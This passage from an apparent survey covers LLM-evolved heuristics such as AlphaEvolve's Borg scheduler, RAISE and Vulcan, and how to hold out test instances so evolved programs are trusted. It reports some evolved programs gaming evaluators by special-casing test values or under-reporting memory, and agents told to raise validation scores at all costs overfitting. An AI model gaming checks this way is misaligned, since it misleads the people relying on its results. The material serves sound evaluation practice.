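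When the search rewarded the average result, the evolved rules admitted 26% to 30% more value than the baseline on average, but less than the baseline on 6% to 8% of the request streams. On the worst 5% of streams, the loss averaged 7% to 9% of the baseline's usual value. These figures are averages over five searches for each version of the objective, and results varied widely between searches.

Most of the losses were on short streams. The rules reject small requests to leave room for larger ones, so when the stream ends early, the batch stays partly empty. FunSearch's packing heuristics lose on short streams for much the same reason. An operator who cares about the total would still choose the evolved rule, but one who has promised every customer a minimum level of service might not.

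### Google's data-centre scheduler

Novikov and colleagues report that an evolved scheduling rule went into production. Google's Borg system assigns computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processor capacity is free, that capacity is stranded because no further job can use it. An early version of AlphaEvolve evolved the function that ranks machines for each job, starting from the function already in production.

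Let c be the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and m the same ratio for memory. The evolved score is

−(c + m + c/m + m/c)

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score, among other objectives. The sum c/m + m/c is smallest, at 2, when the job takes equal shares of both resources. A job that needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory scores −3 on a machine with 4 cores and 16 GB free, where both ratios are 0.5. On a machine with 2.5 cores and 40 GB free, the ratios are 0.8 and 0.2, and the score is −5.25. Choosing that machine would leave 32 GB of memory with only half a core to use it. The terms c and m also favour machines with plenty of free capacity, the opposite of Best Fit.

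Most of the weaknesses that AICHILLES found are unlikely in this set-up. Borg first filters out the machines that can't run the job, and the function only ranks the rest, so it can't assign a job to a machine without room. The function also does only a few arithmetic operations per machine and stores nothing, so its computation grows only in proportion to the number of machines.

The search scored candidates in a simulator, using historical snapshots of workloads and capacity across Google's data centres. Novikov and colleagues then tested the winner on more recent workloads not used in the search, and it beat the production heuristic. After Google deployed it across all its data centres, according to Novikov and colleagues, measurements confirmed the simulator's results and showed that the new function recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be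 stranded. The test on later workloads could reveal overfitting and some distribution shift, and the production measurements could also reveal errors in the simulator.

These are the company's own figures. Novikov and colleagues do not give the simulated gain, the size of the test set or results for individual data centres, so the old heuristic could have done better in some places without this showing in the average. Google also had more reason to publish a success than to report an evolved heuristic that it had to withdraw. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) surveys a group of similar scheduling studies, in which most candidates ran only in simulators or other test set-ups and AlphaEvolve was the only system with a reported production deployment.

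AICHILLES could very probably find a sequence of jobs on which Google's old heuristic packs better than the new one, since simple rules are rarely best on every sequence. That would be a good reason to withdraw the new heuristic only if such sequences were common in Google's data centres. Novikov and colleagues describe the new heuristic as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, so another company could not assume the same gain. Google would also have to repeat the comparison as its jobs and machines change.

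## Searching on varied and adversarial instances

A search can select programs only by how they perform on its instances. Google scored Borg's new rule on workloads from across its data centres, while FunSearch evolved each packing rule on a single distribution of items. Several groups have changed the search so that the winning program performs well on more kinds of input. In the first section's terms, most of them widen D, the distribution the search instances are drawn from, in the hope that it will include U, the inputs met in use.

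### Vary the instances, limit what the model sees

Cheng and colleagues recommend diverse test sets, and one of their tasks shows how to sample them. Cloud providers rent out spare machines, called spot instances, at 60% to 90% below the normal price, but can take them back at any time. The evolved program decides when a job should use spot instances so that it still finishes by its deadline. The evaluator covered many combinations of job, switching delay, region and chip, and the search scored candidates on 30% of the recorded workloads for each combination.

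The best program saved 6% more than the best published rule on the full set, and it missed no deadline. The full set includes the 30% used in the search, and the other 70% come from the same combinations. This is therefore evidence against heavy overfitting, but it can't show how the program would do in a new region.

Variety can also remove a program's advantage. *EoH-S* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reran EoH and FunSearch on 128 packing streams of 200 to 2,000 items. All the streams had Weibull item sizes and bins of capacity 100, so they differed mainly in length. The table compares the new heuristics with the published ones, which came from searches on streams of 5,000 items, by excess bins, as in the bin packing section.

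| Heuristic | 200–500 items, capacity 100 | 5,000 items, capacity 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | 6.27% | 1.61% |
| EoH, as published | 12.16% | 0.44% |
| EoH, searched on the 128 streams | 6.19% | 1.82% |
| FunSearch, as published | 25.10% | 1.93% |
| FunSearch, searched on the 128 streams | 6.23% | 1.59% |

The new heuristics no longer do badly on short streams, but EoH's has also lost its gain on long ones. Both heuristics are now within about 0.2 points of Best Fit. Keeping space for later items helps only on long streams, so a heuristic that isn't given the stream's length has to compromise when its score averages over several lengths. Best Fit is probably close to the best compromise.

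Several differences complicate the comparison. The published heuristics came from other language models and were the best of their searches, while the new figures are averages of three runs. The longest stream used in the search also had only 2,000 items, so a rule that works well at 5,000 would have had little advantage.

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve's programs generalised better when it had fewer inputs or features to work with, such as earlier solutions for small sizes only. This may seem to be a recommendation against searching on varied instances, but they limited what the model was given, not what the evaluator scored. If the evaluator scores every size up to 200 but the model has solutions only for sizes 2 to 10, the program needs a pattern rather than a list of special cases.

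The type of problem probably matters too. In mathematics, one construction often works for every size, so extra examples mainly help a program recognise individual cases. In packing, the best choice depends on which items are coming. Withholding information about the stream of items would stop a program from fitting one kind of stream, but also from adapting to it.

### Search for the hardest nearby instances

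A user who doesn't know how the inputs will change can let a program look for the changes that hurt most. Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, add such a search to the evolution of heuristics. Their objective is to find the heuristic h that maximises

min over s′ in B(S) of score(h, s′)

where S is the set of original search instances and B(S) contains every instance within a distance ε of at least one of them. In words, the best heuristic is the one whose worst score on any nearby instance is highest. If ε is 0, only the original instances count. As ε grows, the heuristic has to cope with almost anything.

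The distance between two instances is the average absolute difference between matching entries in their descriptions. Liu, Figalli and colleagues don't say what these entries are for bin packing, but their settings make sense if each entry is the share of items with a particular size. With 200 possible sizes, a distance of 0.002 would then mean a total difference of 0.4, so the two instances could differ in at most 20% of their items. The largest setting they tried, 0.010, would allow any distribution of sizes.

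The language model evolves heuristics in the usual way. Every five generations, a second search looks for an instance on which the current best heuristic does badly:

1. It starts with eight random item distributions. Each is a mixture of the original distribution and nine basic shapes, such as mostly small items or two separate peaks, described by 18 numbers.
2. If a distribution is too far from the nearest original instance, the program moves it back towards that instance until it is at distance ε.
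3. It draws a stream of items from each distribution, runs the heuristic on it, and mixes and alters the most damaging distributions to make new ones. It does this for four rounds.
4. It adds the worst instance to the search instances and scores all the surviving heuristics again.

The second search makes no language-model calls. A complete run costs about $1.79 in model fees, almost the same as EoH, but uses nearly 18,000 evaluations, compared with 5,000 for EoH.

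The objective is defined by the minimum score, but RAISE uses the mean over all the instances collected so far. Liu, Figalli and colleagues explain that a single outlier would otherwise dominate selection and make it unstable. For example, suppose an instance has 1,000 items of size 110 and bins of capacity 200. No two items fit together, so every heuristic uses 1,000 bins, 82% more than the lower bound of 550. If this were the worst instance for all the heuristics, they would have the same minimum score and the search could not rank them. It would lower every heuristic's mean equally, leaving the ranking unchanged.

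Using the mean gives up the worst-case guarantee, so a heuristic can still win despite one very bad result if it does well elsewhere. RAISE also cannot distinguish a weak heuristic from a hard instance. AICHILLES avoids this problem by comparing each evolved program with the original on the same workload.

For bin packing, the search began with five Weibull streams. Liu, Figalli and colleagues tested the best heuristic it found on five other distributions, with three stream lengths and four bin capacities. The table shows the average number of excess bins. EoH-S normally produces a set of heuristics, but the comparison includes only its best one.

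| Heuristic | 1,000 items | 5,000 items | 10,000 items | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | 2.65% | 1.96% | 1.69% | 2.10% |
| EoH | 7.92% | 4.66% | 3.78% | 5.45% |
| EoH-S, one heuristic | 3.09% | 1.82% | 1.47% | 2.13% |
| RAISE | 2.70% | 1.72% | 1.43% | 1.95% |

Without the search for hard instances, RAISE's average excess was 3.60%, so the search removed most of the excess caused by the shift. But with it, RAISE beat Best Fit, which needs no search, by only 0.15 points, or about one bin in 700. The abstract's claim that earlier methods degrade by up to 19 times is based on items with an exponential distribution, where the excess was 5.30% for EoH, 0.27% for one RAISE version and 0.30% for Best Fit.

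The small lead over Best Fit also depends on the choice of ε. For 5,000 items and a capacity of 200, the four settings averaged 2.86%, 1.67%, 2.02% and 1.93%, from the smallest ε to the largest, against 1.95% for Best Fit. Only the second setting was clearly better, and Liu, Figalli and colleagues used it for their other results. They seem to have chosen it on the same test distributions, which a user facing an unknown shift couldn't do. Two variants, both described roughly as dropping the distance limit, averaged 2.01% and 5.96% over all the sizes, so it is unclear how much the limit contributes.

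The tests also overlap with the method, because three of the five test families (uniform, normal and triangular distributions) are shapes the second search can use to build its hard instances. Real streams that mix several products or change during the day could be quite different.

Liu, Figalli and colleagues say that RAISE remains competitive on the original distribution, but their bin packing tables have no Weibull results. The results for lognormal items hint at a loss. This is the one test distribution on which most of the ordinary evolved heuristics still clearly beat Best Fit. With 5,000 items and a capacity of 200, RAISE had an excess of 1.25%, compared with 0.71% for ReEvo, which does not search for hard instances.

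The other two tasks do include the original distribution. In job-shop scheduling, each job must visit a set of machines in a given order, and the aim is to finish all jobs as early as possible. On the kind of instance used in the search, with 20 jobs, 10 machines and uniform processing times, RAISE's schedules were 23.8% longer than a lower bound, compared with 24.6% for EoH. With 50 jobs and the same distribution, RAISE's schedules were 17.0% longer and EoH's were 15.1% longer. Averaged over all five distributions, RAISE was ahead by 0.2 percentage points on 10 machines and 1.5 on 20.

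In vehicle routing, the program assigns customers to delivery routes as their orders arrive. RAISE's average was 1% better than EoH's with 5 vehicles and within about 0.1% of it with 10 or 15. On the original distribution, with 10 vehicles, RAISE was about 0.5% worse. Ordinary evolved heuristics also held up much better on these two tasks than on packing, which left less room for improvement. The distance limit may also have been tighter for routing. If the entries are the shares of customers with each demand from 1 to 10, the same ε of 0.002 lets the demand change for only 1% of customers.

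### Evolve a set of heuristics

If no single heuristic suits every instance, a search can produce several. EoH-S evolves a set of ten and scores the set by averaging the best result any member achieves on each instance.

The search builds the set one heuristic at a time, starting with the one that has the lowest average excess and then repeatedly adding whichever lowers the set's average excess the most. Suppose heuristic A has excesses of 2%, 2%, 6% and 6% on four streams, B has 2%, 2%, 5% and 8%, and C has 9%, 9%, 1% and 1%. The search picks A first because its average is 4%. Adding B would reduce the set's average to 3.75%, but adding C reduces it to 1.5%, so the search adds C even though it has the worst average of the three.

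Liu, Liu and colleagues ran EoH-S on the same 128 streams as the single-heuristic searches above. Its ten heuristics together had an excess of 5.15% on the shortest streams and 0.33% on 5,000 items with a capacity of 200, compared with 6.27% and 1.61% for Best Fit, so the set avoided the compromise that a single heuristic had to make. Taking the best of any ten heuristics improves the score, but EoH's own top ten reached only 6.18% and 1.58%. The top 100 from each of the other systems did not match the ten from EoH-S either.

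These scores assume that someone can pick the best member for each instance. When planning a delivery route, a user can run all ten heuristics and keep the shortest route, which takes ten times the computation. This is impossible in online packing, where every placement is permanent, so a user would not get the 0.33% that a perfect choice would achieve. In the example above, a user who picked A or C at random for each stream would average 4.5%, worse than using A every time.

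A user could choose a member based on a forecast or the previous day's items. But any program that made this choice would have to learn from known streams, so a new kind of stream could mislead it too. Liu, Liu and colleagues leave automatic selection to future work. The RAISE comparison suggests that one member alone does about as well as Best Fit. That result is not entirely reliable, because Liu, Figalli and colleagues say in one place that EoH-S had 128 varied training instances and in another that it had the same five as the other systems.

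The evidence for routing is stronger. On the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, the search used clustered cities and the test used evenly spread ones. With 500 cities, more than in any search instance, the best of the EoH-S heuristics gave routes 11.1% longer than those of a strong existing solver, compared with 15.7% for the next best set of heuristics. EoH-S also won on TSPLIB, a public collection of these problems, by 9.3% to 16.5%, and on all seven groups of a public vehicle routing library. Other researchers compiled these libraries, so the result doesn't depend only on the distributions that Liu, Liu and colleagues chose. On a public packing library, the lead was at most 0.2 points on four of the five groups and 4.3 points on the fifth.

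Most of the additional computation is evaluation. Scoring 2,000 candidates on 128 instances takes 256,000 runs, which Liu, Liu and colleagues completed in about three hours on one ordinary processor.

### Specialise on purpose, with limits on the code

Dwivedula and colleagues evolve a new heuristic for each workload and accept that it will suit only that workload. They ran 17 existing cache eviction rules on 106 recorded disk workloads, and no rule was the best on even half of them.

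Nobody can carefully review a new program for every workload. After cache rules in their first attempt under-reported their memory use, Dwivedula and colleagues restricted what the model could write. In their system, Vulcan, an evolved function can only score each candidate, leaving the developer's code to rank them, or return a single number, such as how many servers to run. Library functions keep the records and supply statistics such as moving averages. The model writes in a small language called Anvil, which has no pointers, memory allocation, recursion or unlimited loops. As long as the library is sound, an evolved function can't corrupt memory, leak it or run forever.

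These limits would prevent many of the crashes and memory problems that AICHILLES found in other evolved programs, but they don't ensure that a function runs fast or makes good decisions. On average, Vulcan's cache rules took 13.4 times as long to run as the first-in, first-out rule, although some of the human-designed rules took even longer.

Limits on the evolved code can also be too tight. In one trial, an existing rule chose eight objects and the evolved function only picked which of them to evict. When the existing rule was least-recently-used eviction, the evolved version reduced misses by 0.05% to 7.76% compared with first in, first out, while least-recently-used eviction alone reduced them by 0.04% to 7.53%.

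Vulcan's looser limits did little harm on the spot-instance task. Its search used 5% of 21,600 test cases, and the winning program saved an average of $7.12 per job on the full set, compared with about $4.31 for the winner of a search without the limits. When jobs could also move between regions, the program from the limited search saved about 7% less than the one from the unlimited search.

The single-region winner also switches between strategies as it runs. It records how often spot machines have recently been available and moves to normal machines sooner when spot machines look scarce. When programs had no access to that history, the search found a rule that saved only about 40% as much. One program can therefore replace a small set of heuristics if its inputs show which strategy is needed, but the search must still include the conditions that call for each strategy.

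Dwivedula and colleagues used Vulcan to evolve a separate caching rule for each of 32 combinations of workload, cache size and object-size setting. They searched on the first million requests of each recording and tested on the whole recording. Vulcan's rule beat all nine existing algorithms in only 2 of the 32 cases and was among the top three in 13. In the 30 cases where it didn't beat them all, a user who could identify the best existing algorithm would have done at least as well by using it. However, the 32 searches cost only $272 in model fees, or $8.50 each, and used 85 hours of processor time.

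Each recording continues the workload that guided the search, so this test covers only gradual change in one workload. Dwivedula and colleagues tested a larger change on computers with fast and slow memory, where a rule decides which pages of data to move to the fast part. They evolved three rules, each using one benchmark program on an emulator, then ran each rule on four programs on real hardware. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the rules matched or beat a strong human-designed system. The exception was a rule that reached 96% of that system's performance on the program it had evolved on.

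The published rule for this task is a few lines long and uses only how often the computer has accessed each page, tracked with one fast and one slow moving average. This leaves it little room to fit the details of one program. It also works on other programs, which is consistent with the observation by Georgiev and colleagues about constrained inputs, though this is only one task.

Specialisation does not remove the shift, so the user has to run the search again when the workload changes. This is affordable, since each search costs a few dollars, and it takes only a few hours. Dwivedula and colleagues say that what should count as a separate workload, what should trigger a new search, and how to switch safely from the old rule to the new one are still open questions.

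## Held-out tests before an evolved program is trusted

A user who can run a search for a few dollars may have a new program every week, and each one needs a test before it replaces the old one. The order of the steps matters, because some of them use up instances that the user can't get back. One workable order is:

1. Before the search, divide the available instances into search instances, selection instances and a final set. Write down which measure will decide, and the smallest gain worth having.
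2. Run the search on the search instances only.
3. Read the code of the best few programs and check their outputs with separate checking code.
4. Score the programs that pass on the selection instances, choose one and stop changing it.
5. Run that program once on the final set, beside the original program and a simple rule tuned on the search instances.
6. If the program fails, find the cause and keep the original.

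### Three groups of instances

Selection instances are needed because the program with the highest search score may simply be the one that fits the search instances most closely. They can also include kinds of input that were missing from the search. On the GPU sampling task, Opus's program was faster than GPT-5.5's in the measured dimensions but gave wrong answers in 24 dimensions. Including one odd dimension in the selection instances would have reversed the choice.

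Choosing among finalists inflates the winner's score again, though by less because there are few of them. The winner's score on the final test set avoids this bias, but only if nobody chooses or changes anything based on the results.

*SoL-Pi* (2026), a project that uses automated search to make the software around language-model agents cheaper to run, follows this rule strictly. Its developers fixed the measures and tolerances before the experiments and ran the held-out evaluation only on finished candidates. They rejected any candidate that failed and did not start another round of tuning in response.

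Splitting the instances into three groups leaves fewer for the search. This may do little harm, since Hu and Tang's question-sorting loops gained about as much with 16 items as with 256. When the instances come from a log, the most recent period should be the final test set. Days picked at random from the same months share many jobs, so a test on them would miss the gradual changes the program will face in use.

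### How many final instances

Hoeffding's inequality, which underlies the bound on reused search instances, also gives a size for the final set. For one program chosen without looking at the set, the user can set e^(−2Nr²/B²) equal to the accepted risk β. Here r is again the margin and B the score range, and N now counts the final instances. Solving for N gives

N = (B² / 2r²) · ln(1/β)

For a margin of a tenth of the range, r = 0.1B, and the first factor is 1/0.02 = 50. For 95% confidence, β = 0.05 and ln(1/β) = ln 20 = 2.996. The product is 149.8, so the user needs 150 instances.

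If the user chooses ten programs before seeing any result on the set and then tests them all, the union bound replaces ln(1/β) with ln(10/β), and the margin holds for all ten at once, including whichever did best. A user with few instances can therefore merge the selection and final groups, as long as no program changes afterwards.

| Margin, as a share of the score range | Instances for one program | For ten programs fixed in advance |
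|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 38 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 150 | 265 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 1,060 |
| 0.01 | about 15,000 | about 26,500 |

The instances have to be independent. One stream of 10,000 items counts as one instance, and 150 consecutive days from one cluster count as fewer than 150, because one day's jobs resemble the next day's. The range must also cover the worst score the evaluator can give. If invalid programs score −100,000, the range becomes so wide that the formula is useless, so the user should count invalid answers separately.

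A tenth of the range is a coarse margin for bin packing, where the whole gain over Best Fit may be 3%. The margin from Hoeffding's inequality is wide because it must hold for the most variable scores possible, and most real scores vary far less. A paired comparison also narrows the margin. It runs both programs on the same instances and uses only the differences in score, so an instance's difficulty cancels out if it affects both programs equally. If the two programs' scores have a correlation of 0.9, a paired comparison needs only a tenth as many instances as a comparison of two separate samples.

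The small test sets common in the field can still be useful when a program's lead varies little from one test instance to the next. *EPOCH* tested packing rules on six held-out sets of five streams each. For five instances, the Hoeffding margin is 55% of the range of possible values. But if the lead over Best Fit varied by only 0.2 points from stream to stream, a paired t-test, a standard test of whether an average difference is real, would give a margin of about 0.2 points. The t-test assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve, and five values are too few to confirm that.

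Five streams are also too few to reliably catch rare but severe failures. Even if a program gives valid answers on 150 streams, the user can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about 2% of streams. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 streams without a failure.

### What happens when a held-out set is used again

A held-out score is reliable because the program does not depend on the held-out instances. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that this independence ends as soon as somebody changes a model in response to its score. This applies to manual changes as well as automated search. If a user rewrites the prompt after a disappointing final score and starts again, the second program depends a little on the final set.

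*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates a careful analyst who overfits to held-out data. The data had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss, so no classifier could be expected to get more than 50% of new examples right. The analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in the training data and kept only those that predicted it in the same direction in the held-out data. A classifier built from 500 of them scored over 63% on both sets. Each check looked like good practice, but together they selected attributes that happened to fit the held-out examples.

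The same study introduced an algorithm called Thresholdout, or the reusable holdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out data. Applied to evolved programs, it works like this:

1. It computes the program's average score on the search instances and on the held-out instances.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with a little random noise added to the threshold, it returns the search score. The user learns only that the two roughly agree.
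3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose Thresholdout's threshold is 4 points. For a program with a search score of 90 and a held-out score of 88, it returns 90. For a program that scores 95 and 84, it returns a score near 84 and reduces the budget by one. When Dwork and colleagues had a simulated analyst use Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was correct to within the threshold. In a second data set with 20 weakly useful attributes, the analyst still found a good classifier.

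Thresholdout can answer a very large number of questions, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, puts the limit on such failures at roughly the square of the number of held-out instances. But the constants in the proven guarantee are large. For 100 tests, a budget of 10 failures, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 14 million held-out instances, while using a fresh set of 415 for each test would give the same guarantee with 41,500 in total. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the constants for direct use, and in their simulation a looser setting worked with 10,000 examples, though the proven guarantee did not cover it.

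The answer can also be wrong by up to the threshold, which is a problem if the gain in question is only 2%.

### The Ladder

The Ladder, the leaderboard algorithm by Blum and Hardt, reveals less than Thresholdout because it tracks only the best score so far. With scores from 0 to 1 and higher scores better, its steps are:

1. It stores the best score released so far and a step size, such as 0.1.
2. It scores each new program on the held-out instances.
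3. If the program beats the stored best by more than one step, the Ladder rounds its score to the nearest multiple of the step, releases it and stores it as the new best.
4. Otherwise it returns the old best again.

With a step of 0.1, the stored score can rise at most about ten times, however many programs the user submits, so the replies reveal little about the held-out instances. By the theorem in *The Ladder*, with that step and a further margin of 0.1, about 5,200 instances are enough for 100 tests, 7,900 for 10,000 tests and 10,700 for a million. The number needed grows slowly, but even 5,200 is far more than most program searches have, and the total error can still reach a fifth of the score range.

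Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder without a fixed step. It releases a new score only if a program beats the best one so far by more than one standard error of the paired difference. They call this test heuristic, since it ignores the repeated testing and the dependence on earlier answers. They also simulated an attack that needs no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits random answers, keeps those that get more than half right, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels, an ordinary leaderboard soon gave this worthless entry a strong score, while the Ladder's error stayed about as small as chance alone would produce. On 1,785 real entries to a Kaggle contest with little overfitting, the Ladder gave nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system.

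When several searches share one held-out set, giving each its own Ladder weakens the protection. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of held-out instances needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten searches with separate Ladders would need about ten times as many. Sending all candidates through a single Ladder avoids this.

Some recent evidence suggests that the Ladder is useful with language models. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), Claude-based agents improved machine-learning models against a validation set. On the classification tasks, the Ladder produced valid confidence bounds on the true accuracy, narrow enough to separate the best models from earlier ones. When the agents could access the validation data and were told to raise the validation score at all costs, they overfitted. At 38 of 102 checkpoints,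 the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on separate held-out data.

Most evolved programs are better tested on fresh instances than on reused ones, because a new packing problem or random map takes almost no compute to generate. Thresholdout and the Ladder are useful when instances are scarce, as with recorded failures of a real system. Both assume that instances are drawn at random from the distribution that matters, and neither protects against evaluator exploits.

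### Cases the model cannot guess

Instances that nobody has seen can still be predictable. Gallego drew six rules from the GPU experiments:

- Check that the task description does not name the held-out cases, as three of Gallego's did.
- Assume that the model already knows every value on a short public list, such as the standard primes or hash lengths.
- Do not rely on a prompt that forbids special cases, because a program can obey the wording and still branch on a value it reads at run time.
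- Know what each check misses, including code reading.
- Measure performance on the held-out cases as well as correctness. Eight of the nine programs that neglected the unmeasured cases gave correct answers there but ran slower than the starting program.
- Give the cause of each failure along with the failure rate.

Gallego's proof supports the second rule by showing that a program inflates its score less by special-casing individual values as each value becomes less likely. Three well-known primes cover most of the standard encryption schemes of one kind, so a program can handle that choice with three branches. If the test instead draws a problem size from 100,000 possible values, a program with special code for 100 sizes has only a 0.1% chance of having code for the size drawn. Sizes between the usual powers of two work for the same reason. The sizes 192 and 1,536 exposed two programs whose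 special branches covered only powers of two.

The proof covers only programs that name individual values. A program can also divide all sizes into ranges and treat each range differently, and in one of Gallego's simulations this inflated the score about 47 times as much as naming values did. Random sizes don't protect against this, but changing the data itself can, for instance by putting most of the points in one bucket instead of spreading them evenly, or by using only items smaller than any in the search.

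A held-out test can also be too broad. If users only run transforms with power-of-two sizes, it doesn't matter that a program is slow at size 1,536. Hidden cases should be unexpected to the model but possible in real use. The task description should also state the full range of valid inputs, because otherwise a failure may only show that the model wasn't told which inputs to handle.

A single held-out case per task, as in Gallego's experiments, can expose a fault, but passing it is weak evidence of average performance. The cause of a poor held-out result also affects what to do about it. If memory speed limits both the evolved program and the original, nothing needs repair, but a wrong constant is a reason to distrust the rest of the code.

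### A second way to measure

Rerunning the search's evaluator repeats any fault it has, so the final test needs validity checks that share no code with that evaluator. Dwivedula and colleagues found the under-reported memory by inspecting their cache rules by hand. A memory checker, a standard tool that monitors a program's memory use as it runs, can often catch bugs like the ones their evaluator missed.

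Some answers must satisfy an equation that the program did not need to use to find them. Gallego's checker for the sumcheck task compares the GPU's output with a reference calculation and also confirms that two of the returned values add up to the total over the whole table. The second check would catch an indexing mistake that the program and the reference shared. For a packing rule, the equivalent is to confirm that every item is in exactly one bin and no bin is over capacity.

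Speed-ups need a separate check because timings vary. Before the test, the user should time the original program against itself. On one of Gallego's cryptographic tasks, whose runs take a millisecond or less, repeated scores varied by about 10%, so a 5% speed-up on that task could be noise.

### Simple rules as competitors

The original and evolved programs should both run on every final instance and be compared on answer quality, running time, memory and crashes, as in Zhou and colleagues' tool. Reporting only the average gain may hide that the evolved rule does worse on one stream in fifteen.

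To find out whether the search was necessary, the user needs to compare the evolved program with a simple rule tuned on the same search instances, such as the two-threshold packing rule. A comparison with the original program does not show this. If the evolved program and the simple rule tie, the simple rule is probably the better choice, because the user can predict where it will fail and retune it in minutes.

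### What reading the code finds

Reading the code takes little effort and comes before the final set because it can rule out a program without using any instances. A text search for comparisons between a setting and a fixed number found every GPU program with an explicit special branch, but it also flags harmless programs. For example, Opus's program for one hash function had a separate, equally well-tuned branch for each of the three sizes the task allowed, and it was still slightly faster than the original on the held-out size.

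The text search can't find a slightly wrong constant or a slowdown with no visible cause, such as the multiplication routine that lost its speed without any new branch. A reader is unlikely to notice either without running the program under the new conditions.

A coverage tool, which records the lines that run, helps a little by showing which lines no search instance ran and selection therefore never tested. The tool would have flagged the branch with the wrong constant. It would not have caught the sampling program, which used its 32-dimensional code in 24 dimensions, because the search had run that code many times.

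When the fast code and the untested code are in separate branches, a wrapper can call the evolved program for the settings that passed the test and the original for everything else. With such a wrapper, the sumcheck program would have kept its eightfold speed-up for products of two tables and, for products of three, matched the original instead of running 10% slower. This works only when the wrapper can identify the case before either program starts.

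### Matching the test to the claim

How much testing a program needs depends on what the user wants to claim. A cap set needs few of these steps, but even all of them are not enough to show that a rule works everywhere.

| Claim | Test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This one object has the stated property | One exact verification, by code independent of the search | Whether a better object exists |
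| This construction works for every size | A proof, after checks on sizes that the search did not score | Sizes outside the proof's conditions |
| This program is a faster replacement for the old one | Correctness and speed on undisclosed settings, and a test for every line that the search never ran | Settings and data unlike any in the test |
| This rule is better for our workload | A paired comparison on later, unused instances, with a tuned simple rule, then monitoring in use | Changes in the workload between checks |
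| This heuristic is good in general | Several distributions and sizes that played no part in the search, and a deliberate search for failures | Every kind of input that nobody thought to try |

To monitor an evolved program, the user replays recorded inputs through the old program and compares its results with the evolved program's. Each day's inputs are new, so the comparison does not reuse a held-out set. However, a daily check with a 5% false alarm rate will produce about 18 false alarms a year, so a stricter limit or a check on weekly totals would be better.

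A search for failures proves that the program can fail if it finds an input that crashes it. If the search finds nothing, the user can't estimate a failure rate from the result, as they could from a random sample, because the tool did not choose its inputs at random.

No finite test can show that a program is right on every input. A program that fails on one input in a million will pass 3,000 random tests about 99.7% of the time. Even a very large sample can't show how a program will behave on kinds of input missing from the sample. The margins above hold only for the distribution that supplied the instances, and the user has to judge from knowledge of the job whether future inputs will come from that distribution.
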